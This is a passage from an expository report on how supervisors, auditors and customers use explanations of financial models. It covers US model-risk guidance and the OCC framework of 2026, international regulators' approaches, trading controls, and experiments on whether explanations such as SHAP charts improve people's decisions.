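The FinRegLab test counted a route as successful if the model's estimate fell below 10%, whether or not the person's real risk would have fallen. A lender could learn more by tracking refused applicants who made the suggested changes and were later approved. If they defaulted more often than other borrowers with the same score, the letters would be helping people improve their scores without making them safer borrowers.

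## What supervisors and auditors ask of explanations

A lender's validators can run its model to check the reasons in a refusal letter, which the applicant cannot do, and a bank examiner can ask for their results. This checking is part of model risk management, a bank's procedures for building, validating, monitoring and governing its models. Explanations are only one kind of evidence in these procedures, and regulators disagree about how much weight to give them.

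### From the development file to the examiner

When a bank wants to replace its credit-card scorecard with a boosted model, an explanation is useful at five points but never enough by itself.

| Stage | What an explanation can show | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Features that look like mistakes | A test on later loans |
| Independent validation | Why the model disagrees with a simpler one | Repayment records to show which is right |
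| Monitoring | That the borrowers or the data have changed | Defaults compared with forecasts |
| Internal audit | That the bank can reproduce the reasons it gave | A check that its method for choosing reasons is sound |
| Examination | What the model relies on | The results of the bank's own tests |

The developers record the model's purpose, data, assumptions and tests. A SHAP ranking can expose an error at this stage. If the top feature is the number of phone calls between the bank and the customer, someone should check whether the debt-collection team made any of them. If it did, the feature partly records the defaults the model is supposed to predict. Dropping the feature fixes that fault, but only a test on later loans will show whether the remaining features predict well.

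Next, people who did not build the model look for its faults. US regulators call this "effective challenge" in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they issued in April 2026. The challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, the independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They have three main tests besides explanations.

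Benchmarking compares the model with another one. Suppose a validator scores 10,000 past borrowers with both the boosted model and the old scorecard, and the two estimates differ by more than two percentage points for 600 of them. For those 600, the boosted model's estimated risk averages 6% and the scorecard's 10%. SHAP values show that the boosted model lowers its estimates substantially for these people because they have held an account for many years. This explains the disagreement, but the validator needs the repayment records to see which model is more accurate. Of the 600, 54 defaulted. The scorecard predicted 60, a difference that chance could easily produce, while the boosted model predicted 36, about three standard deviations too low. The validator now knows that the boosted model underestimates risk for this group and that account age is the first feature to examine.

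In a sensitivity analysis, the validator changes the model's inputs and checks how its estimates respond. To imitate a recession, the validator might cut every borrower's income by a fifth. Each borrower's debt-to-income ratio must then rise to match, or the test will use impossible records. If the average estimated risk rises only from 4.0% to 4.1%, the model will give little warning of a downturn. A low ranking for income in a SHAP chart might suggest this too, but the chart describes how the model separates borrowers at today's incomes.

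Outcomes analysis is the only one of the three that tests the model's forecasts against what borrowers later did. It is slow because lenders have to wait for those outcomes.

Once the model is in use, explanations can give an early warning that its forecasts may no longer be accurate. If the bank starts lending through a price-comparison website, it may attract customers with short credit histories, and the share of the SHAP total that comes from credit history might jump from 8% to 20% within weeks. The defaults that would show whether the forecasts are still accurate may take a year. If the forecasts turn out too low, the bank may add an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, until it can rebuild the model. If the overlay pushes an applicant past the cut-off, the model's SHAP values no longer account for her whole score, so they don't fully explain why she was refused.

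Under the US guidance, internal auditors judge whether the bank's procedures are rigorous and whether staff follow them. They generally do not repeat the validators' work. An auditor can pick refusal letters at random and ask the bank to reproduce the reasons, which it can do only if it has stored the applicant's data, the model version, the reference group and the explainer's settings. If 5% of letters give the wrong main reason, a sample of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. But reproducing the reasons proves only that the bank followed its procedure, because a bank that got a wrong reason by ranking on absolute SHAP value will get the same wrong reason again.

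US regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a bank's documents should let a supervisor assess why a model made specific predictions. They add that supervisors will have to train their staff to follow these documents, since even readable models can be hard to understand.

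### Models the bank did not build

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half of the firms in the UK's 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

Supervisors differ on how much a bank must understand about a model it buys from a supplier. The US guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for these models. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts validation that uses the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and treats a supplier's model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. The US guidance of 2026 expects a bank to learn about a supplier's design, data and performance, and to keep comparing the model's output with results.

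A bank that can send test cases to the supplier's model can do some of this without the code. If the supplier blames high card use for a poor score, the bank can lower card use in a copy of the file and see whether the score improves. It can also score the same 500 test files every month. If any score changes, the supplier has changed the model, and the bank's earlier explanations may be out of date. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules on model changes don't make clear what counts as a change in an AI model, particularly one that updates itself as new data arrive.

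### The American guidance of April 2026

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance that US banks came to know by the Federal Reserve's label, SR 11-7. Banks followed it until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it.

The new guidance is narrower in several ways:

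- **Size.** It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can apply to a smaller bank that has unusually many or complex models.
- **Kind of model.** A model is a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them do not count. A scorecard would presumably be a model, because its points come from statistics, but a rule that refuses every bankrupt applicant would not.
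- **Kind of AI.** It leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as starting a payment. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance therefore covers a boosted credit model at a large bank, but not a language model that reads applications and recommends decisions. If a bank used XGBoost for the score and a language model to write up the reasons, the guidance would cover only the XGBoost model.

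The guidance mentions interpretability only once. To validate a model's design, a bank can examine the theory behind it, but the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. A bank can therefore choose benchmarking instead. The guidance does not state which interpretability measures are good enough or how a bank should test them.

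The older American documents were more explicit about explainability. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, withdrew the 2011 guidance and the agency's handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2021 edition of that handbook required banks to determine whether the explainability of a hard-to-evaluate model suited the model's use. It also instructed examiners to check whether a bank's risk ratings for models took explainability into account. The April guidance does not replace either instruction.

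The agencies also state that the guidance is not enforceable and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly weaker, because it limits this assurance to non-compliance "alone". Under a footnote to the guidance, the agencies may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. An examiner could not criticise a bank merely for skipping a recommended validation, but could act if the bank sent applicants false reasons for refusal generated by its model, because that breaks a separate law.

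The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the change makes the guidance more flexible and lightens expectations for validating suppliers' models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not fit language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It also argues that guidance can bind banks whatever it is called, since the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule. On this view, examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its generative AI and who challenges the results.

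The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The regulators promised in April to ask the public for information about model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", but did not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

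### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Since an executive order that autumn, federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" as their term for all artificial intelligence. The OCC explains this in a footnote, and in another discloses that it used such tools to help prepare the document.

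The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and market activities, among other uses. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. It has sixteen components, including data governance, testing and internal audit. Examiners should judge a system mostly by the damage it could do, not by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

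*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of nine factors that a bank may weigh when it rates the risk of an AI use. The others include how far the system acts alone, how easily the bank can reverse a decision, and the effect on customers. The OCC also warns that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, and that a bank's legal duties stay the same. A bank that lets a language model decide on loans must still give accurate reasons for refusals, but the evidence on how language models explain their own forecasts suggests that the bank would struggle to do so.

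Like the April guidance, the framework creates no obligations. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it contains the questions an examiner may ask.

In a spring report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC listed "lack of explainability" and validation among the challenges of advanced AI. It also acknowledged that banks might consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for material financial decisions.

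In September 2026 the state regulators' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). States supervise about 79% of US banks. Most US banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so for many of them the state playbook may matter more than the federal guidance.

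### Accepting models that nobody can fully explain

The fullest official discussion of explainability in finance is a September 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. The paper lists five limits of explanation methods. The right-hand column of the table adds a check that a validator could run for each limit.

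| Limit | What can go wrong | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not match the model's decision | Change the named features and run the model again |
| Instability | A small change in the data may give a very different explanation | Explain near-identical applicants and compare |
| Failure to generalise | The explanation may not hold for a wider population | Repeat it on later or different borrowers |
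| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct | Try the method on a formula with a known answer |
| Misleading interpretation | A false explanation may look plausible | Let auditors compute their own |

None of these checks would satisfy a supervisor who wanted a complete account of a large neural network. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think banks would struggle to meet many existing rules with such models if supervisors read the rules strictly. They also point out that riskier models usually face more demands for explanation, and that a lack of explainability itself raises a model's risk rating. As a result, banks have to explain more about the models they are least able to explain.

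Supervisors' first approach is to set different standards for different uses. A model that affects customers or could cause large losses needs a better explanation than one that sorts internal documents. If one explanation method is not enough, a supervisor could require several. A developer who picks a complex model should have to show how much better it performs than simpler ones, including on inputs very different from the usual ones.

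Their more controversial proposal is a waiver. A supervisor could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, provided its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would need safeguards:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable outputs;
- continuous monitoring, stronger controls on data and more human oversight;
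- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions;
- for high-impact uses, readiness to stop using the model as soon as a serious flaw appears.

A circuit breaker for a credit model might count the applicants whose data lie outside the range of the training records. If they made up more than 5% of a day's applicants, the software could switch to the old scorecard until someone had investigated.

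The argument for waivers is that a ban would deprive banks of better forecasts. A lender that predicts default more accurately makes fewer bad loans and turns away fewer good borrowers. The argument against waivers is that complex models may not forecast better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which doubts that complex models always beat readable ones. The credit studies described earlier have mixed results, so a complex model should have to beat a good additive model as well as logistic regression to earn a waiver.

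A second weakness of waivers is that a model earns one by performing better on past loans, but an opaque model is most dangerous in conditions that past loans don't contain. More testing on old data cannot fix this. Circuit breakers help only if the unusual conditions show up in the inputs. If borrowers with ordinary files start to default because a large local employer has closed, the circuit breaker won't trip.

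### Models that set a bank's capital

Explainability matters most to supervisors when a model determines how much capital a bank must have. Capital is money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Under the international Basel rules, a bank gives each loan a risk weight and must have capital worth at least 8% of the weighted total. Some banks are allowed to calculate the weights using their own models' estimates of default risk. A model that underestimates risk saves such a bank money, so the bank has a reason not to look hard for the error.

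The Basel Committee, which writes these rules, warned in 2001 that a "black box" that a bank's staff do not understand well gives no confidence in its estimates. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has nonetheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk, and that some supervisors now allow or recognise the practice.

Dutch supervisors note that the rules for these models require their results to be "plausible and intuitive". A correct estimate could fail this test. For example, a model might find that borrowers with several credit cards default less than those with one, which sounds wrong but could be right if earlier lenders had already checked those with several carefully.

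Outcomes analysis would be a better test, but it is weakest for the safest loans. A bank with loans to 2,000 large companies and an estimated default risk of 0.2% a year expects four defaults a year. If the true risk is 0.4%, it should expect eight, but the number varies a lot by chance. A validator who wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a sound model would have to wait for a year with at least nine defaults, which happens in only about 41% of years even at the higher risk. The calculation also assumes that companies default independently, but many fail together in recessions, which makes a single quiet year even less informative.

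An explanation can help here because it doesn't require observed defaults. If SHAP values show that the low estimates depend mainly on a company's recent share-price gains, a validator can ask how the estimates would change in a crash. This does not prove that the estimates are too low, but it gives the bank something to test.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise to limit the damage from undetected errors: supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loans, or apply a stricter output floor to them. The output floor in the Basel III reforms stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the total under standard weights. If the standard weights give £10 billion and the bank's models give £5 billion, the bank must use £7.25 billion. Its minimum capital at 8% is then £580 million instead of £400 million. A floor of 85% for opaque models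 would raise it to £680 million.

A floor works whether or not anyone understands the model. But it also penalises a bank whose low estimates are correct, which reduces the incentive to build an accurate model.

### Canada, Britain, Singapore and the insurers

Few financial authorities have written special rules for AI. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) attribute this to existing rules on governance, risk and consumer protection, which already cover the same themes. They advise supervisors to tell banks what level of explainability they expect and what qualities to look for when choosing an explanation method, but the American guidance of 2026 does neither.

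Other countries have gone further, mostly through guidance on models in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare them:

| Authority | What it asks for on explanation |
|---|---|
| Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI (draft of guideline E-23, 2023) | A model should be explainable as to how it reached an outcome, and validators should check that the people concerned can understand it |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) | Lack of explainability counts towards a model's complexity, and model users should know its merits and limits |
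| Monetary Authority of Singapore (fairness and transparency principles) | Customers should have ways to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review |
| International insurance supervisors, IAIS (2025) | Insurers should meaningfully explain outcomes, especially where they affect customers or solvency |

Canada's draft comes closest to making explanation a condition of using a model. OSFI published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Britain allows opaque models but counts them as more complex, which tends to put them in a higher risk tier and bring them more scrutiny. Singapore's principles concern the customer more than the validator. The Monetary Authority has also observed that generative AI lacks established methods for explaining its output, and that for some uses correct answers to test it against are hard to find.

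The IAIS paper is the most practical of the four. It names Shapley values and LIME as tools that could accompany a complex system, and asks insurers to recognise the tools' limits. If the tools are too limited and the stakes are high, an insurer could consider a simpler model, or use the complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. If the desired explanation is not possible, the insurer should add other controls, such as human oversight and better data management, and document them.

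The IAIS also shows how an insurer might use SHAP values to tell a customer that her premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on vehicle type and 20% on location. This message is easy to read, but it leaves out what the insurer compared her with and whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium, so a careful driver and a reckless one could receive the same message.

### Trading algorithms

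Securities regulators' rules for automated trading focus on testing, limits and records, and require hardly any explanation of individual trades.

In the United States, the central rule is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker that sends orders to an exchange must have controls that automatically reject orders above set limits on price, size or credit. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

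Under the European Union's MiFID II directive of 2014, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its supervisor that it does so, and the supervisor can request a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, controls and tests. The European Commission's detailed rules of 2016 required firms to test algorithms before using them, to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and to check that their systems could handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. High-frequency traders must keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones.

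The strategy description is the closest thing to an explanation in these rules, and it is a global one. A fund could write that it buys shares that have fallen more than similar ones and sells them within a day. The fund doesn't have to show which features led it to buy a particular share at 10:32.

The collapse of Knight Capital, an American broker, shows why regulators care more about limits than about explanations. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth ran old code that sent out millions of unwanted orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year for breaking the market access rule. SHAP values would not have helped, because the orders did not come from a forecast. A working limit on the firm's total position would have stopped them within minutes.

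Limits suit trading because the harm is mostly financial and grows with each order, so software can cap it at, say, $5 million. Credit has no equivalent limit, because a cap on daily lending protects the bank but does not help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. A refused borrower also needs to know what to correct, whereas the buyer of a share has no claim to know why the seller sold it.

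Explanations could still matter to a securities regulator that suspects manipulation, such as placing large orders and cancelling them to mislead other traders. Order records show what an algorithm did and when, but not whether it learned to place those orders because they moved the price. To find that out, the regulator would have to examine the model.

### Explainability, testing or accountability

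Supervisors who put explainability first argue that the other controls depend on it. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, holds that people cannot critically assess a model's results if they cannot understand, explain or reproduce them. Explanation can also reveal problems early, as when it exposed the feature that counted debt-collection calls before the bank had made any loans with the new model.

Others would rely more on tests, and the April guidance leans this way by accepting benchmarking as an alternative to interpretability. They can point out that explanation alone would not have revealed the boosted model's error on the 600 borrowers, since SHAP values described its wrong estimates as accurately as they would have described right ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a middle position. They would normally require explanation but allow limited exceptions for models that perform strongly.

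A third approach starts with who is responsible for the result. The OCC's framework covers who monitors a system, who is accountable for it and what happens if it fails. The IAIS wants clear accountability within an insurer for making AI output explainable and fair. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. This approach can cover language models, which change often and don't explain themselves reliably. But accountability can become a formality if the accountable person doesn't understand the system's output. If an officer must approve 200 recommendations a day and six are wrong, her approval is little protection unless she has some way to identify the errors.

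How much supervisors and auditors should rely on explanations, rather than on tests and limits, seems to depend on whether and how soon a model's mistakes become visible. A daily trading model produces results quickly, so they can rely mostly on tests and limits. A credit model's errors take a year to appear among the people it accepts and never appear among those it refuses, so explanations matter more.

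Explanations of a credit model can't show how accurate its risk estimates are for applicants the bank rejects, but the bank can check by lending to a few of them. For example, it could lend £2,000 each to 500 of these applicants, chosen at random from those with an estimated default risk of about 16%. If the estimate is right, about 80 will default and the bank will lose up to £160,000, less the interest from the others. If only 40 default, the bank has been rejecting these applicants based on an estimate twice as high as their actual risk.

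## Whether explanations help the people who read them

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers test this by giving different groups of people different explanations, or none, and comparing what they understand and decide.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

These experiments measure up to four things:

- **Understanding.** The reader can say what the model relied on.
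- **Confidence.** The reader feels able to judge the model's output, or trusts it.
- **Following good advice.** The reader accepts the output when it is right.
- **Rejecting bad advice.** The reader challenges the output when it is wrong.

Suppose a credit model is right about 90 applicants in 100. Without explanations, a loan officer follows it on 80 of those 90 and overrules four of its ten mistakes, so she makes 84 correct decisions. With explanations, she trusts it more. She follows it on 87 of the 90 but overrules only one mistake, so she makes 88 correct decisions. Her accuracy improves even though she has almost stopped catching the model's mistakes. If the model were right about only 60 applicants in 100 and she followed and overruled it at the same rates, the explanations would cut her correct decisions from about 69 to 62.

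### Judging a refused loan

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an experiment published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, measured all four outcomes. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they were the applicant in each of five credit applications. An algorithm had helped decide each one, and the researchers warned that it could make mistakes. Participants chose whether to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

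Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the algorithm used a record of a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, it refused someone because of a real debt-collection account and ignored an income of £180,000 and low card use. In the third, it did not consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the algorithm's exact rule. The table shows the results for the first explanation and the change from it, in percentage points, for each of the others.

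| Outcome | Data list | Features used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the most important feature | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Understood the algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on a false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
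| Challenged the refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

People who learned which features the algorithm used named the most important one more often and felt more confident. They were also slightly better at spotting the false record, but much worse at challenging the two refusals that rested on poor reasoning. Adding the exact rule made them even worse at challenging those refusals and did not raise their confidence further.

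Belton and colleagues suggest that readers who see the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. They did not design the experiment to test this idea, but it would explain why the rule did so much damage. A reader can confirm that an applicant has a debt-collection account and that the rule refuses such applicants, and then accept the refusal.

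The two poorly reasoned refusals were mistakes only according to the researchers' own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment, since no real borrower repaid or defaulted. A participant who thought that a recent debt collection outweighed a high salary was not obviously wrong. The false record is a cleaner test because participants could check it against the applicant's profile, and the effect there was small.

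The overall scores also depend on the mix of cases. Participants judged 82% of the decisions correctly with the data list and 75% with the combined explanation and rule, but three of the five decisions were mistakes. If a lender were usually right, the gap in average accuracy would be much smaller, though wrongly refused applicants would be just as likely to accept the mistake. Because every group received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether any explanation is better than none.

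### Savers and automated advice

*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) tested whether explanations of why a life insurance contract suits a customer help, using a simplified robo-advisor called Robex. A robo-advisor is an online service that recommends investments based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire. French law requires sellers of life insurance, which many people in France use as a savings plan, to give these explanations.

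Bertrand described the design in a talk, *Quel degré de contrôle* (2023). The 256 participants entered their goals, their appetite for risk and their existing assets. Robex then gave half of them a correct recommendation and half an incorrect one. In each half, one group got no explanation. The other three got explanations that linked what they had entered to the recommendation, through a fixed chart, an adjustable chart or a conversation. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and answered test questions about it, such as how risky it was.

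The explanations did not improve participants' understanding or their ability to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The conversational version increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment. People understood incorrect recommendations less well but did not necessarily reject them. Each of the eight groups had only 32 people, so a gap of up to about 24 percentage points between two groups could easily arise by chance. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit.

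Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, ran a much larger test with real customers of a French robo-advisor, covering 4,645 savings contracts over 105 days. The service gave each customer a risk score from 2 (mostly capital-protected funds) to 10 (entirely shares). Some customers, chosen at random, also saw a bar chart of factors behind the score, such as their investment horizon and attitude to risk. Customers accepted the recommended score for 55.3% of contracts with the chart and 54.6% without it. By a rough calculation, the true effect lies between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 3.5.

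The chart also had no effect on how far customers moved from the recommended score or how often they explored other options. Many seem to have already made up their minds. Customers chose a different score on 2,093 contracts, and on 1,645 of these they took more risk than the service recommended. Many went straight to 10. The device mattered more than the chart, with the odds of accepting the recommendation 37% higher on a phone than on a computer.

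One reason for the lack of effect may be that the chart described the typical customer with the same score, so it gave little information about why a particular customer had received it. The study includes only people who signed a contract, so it can't show whether the chart attracted or deterred anyone. It also can't show whether accepting the recommendation was a good idea, because that would require knowing which portfolio suited each customer.

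Explanations changed behaviour in a game with real money. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants chose whether to use a human or algorithmic adviser, with one of five kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation mattered less while the model performed perfectly. After the model failed, fewer people abandoned it if they had received fuller explanations of its features or its accuracy. Staying with a model is helpful if it is good but has had bad luck, which is common in markets, and harmful if it has stopped working.

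### Professionals reviewing cases

The best evidence on finance professionals comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and academic colleagues. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw a model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons, and decided whether each case was a risk. The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differ in how they fill in absent features, against showing no explanation.

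The table gives odds ratios for five versions. For accuracy and confidence, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, it means the version was as clear as the average explanation.

| How the calculation fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered copies of the case with a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
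| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| From the data, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, but the first three in the table clearly raised confidence. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of reporting high confidence to 61%. Professional analysts took about 12% less time than the other reviewers on a typical case but were no more accurate.

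The accuracy estimates are imprecise. If reviewers decided 80% of cases correctly without explanations, the true figure with the average-value version could be from about 72% to 85%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Their results fit that concern but do not prove it, because the accuracy figures combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

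Mathematical tests of the explanations did not predict how people would respond to them. The version that filled in zeros did best on a test that removes the most important features and measures how much the model's certainty falls, yet reviewers found it the least clear. Reviewers also tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

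Research outside finance suggests how explanations might lead people to follow bad advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price-estimation task with AI advice, either with or without feature explanations. They counted how often people dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one and how often they corrected a mistake by taking its advice. Finding the AI more transparent was directly linked to adopting fewer wrong answers. But it was also linked to trusting the AI's competence more and holding it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were linked to adopting more wrong answers. The researchers found no comparable effects on corrected mistakes. They randomised only the explanations, so the links between attitudes and errors are correlations.

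Experiments with professional traders and auditors seem to be scarce. Evite and colleagues' interviews with 20 finance professionals suggest that people adopt tools they find easy to understand, but the interviews recorded opinions, not decisions. The fraud results may not carry over to trading. An analyst can often establish whether a transaction was fraudulent, but a model that predicts a share's direction may be useful even if it is wrong on 47 days out of 100, so a trader who rejects one wrong forecast may have been lucky. Auditors have a different task, checking whether the explanation is accurate, and none of these experiments measured that.

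### What readers take from each format

People often read more into an explanation than it contains. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of why a model gave Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit, a low score of 31: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied. The researchers asked the same four questions about each explanation. The table shows how many of the nine inferred an answer that the explanation did not support.

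| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | Answered by the chart | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature raise or lower the score? | Answered by the chart | 4 | 6 |
| What would increasing this feature do? | 4 | 1 | Answered by the curves |
| What would raise the score to 50? | 3 | Answered by the counterfactual | Answered by the curves |

Participants generally read each format correctly on the questions it could answer. Their mistakes came from guesses that seemed reasonable. One person assumed that features with negative contributions must have low values and concluded that Alex should increase them. Most participants treated the features in the counterfactual as the most important ones, although a counterfactual shows only the smallest change that would alter the result.

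The curves are less complete than the table suggests. Participants added up the effects of changing several features, and Xuan and colleagues counted this as correct. Adding effects fails when features interact, as high utilisation and a missed payment do in the two-feature credit example.

Explaining an AI system through conversation can lead people to rely on it too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide on loan applications with an AI system's help. Those who could ask a chat assistant about the system understood it better and trusted it more than those who used a dashboard of explanations. But both groups relied on the system too much, and people whose assistant was built on a language model did so even more. In the Robex experiment, too, conversation raised trust without improving decisions.

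None of these experiments tested whether a counterfactual helps a refused applicant get approved later, although that is its main appeal. Research on loan feedback often measures preferences instead. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read 32 pairs of messages from a bank official and chose the more useful one in each pair. Like usefulness ratings of generated narratives, these choices measure what people prefer, not whether the messages lead to better decisions.

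Xuan and colleagues found that showing people more explanations did not reliably correct their misreadings. Participants who saw all three formats together tended to settle on one and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chat assistant that gave the right explanation also left many mistakes uncorrected, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

The researchers then built an assistant that warns people when a chart cannot support the conclusion they are drawing. If someone tries to rank features from the curves, for example, it explains that the curves show the effect of changing one feature and offers a chart that does rank them. In an online study with 316 people, the assistant significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that a SHAP chart or a set of curves could not support. The study measured how well people read explanations,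 not the quality of their credit decisions. A lender could try the same idea in a refusal letter by adding a sentence under the reasons saying that the list does not show what would have changed the decision.
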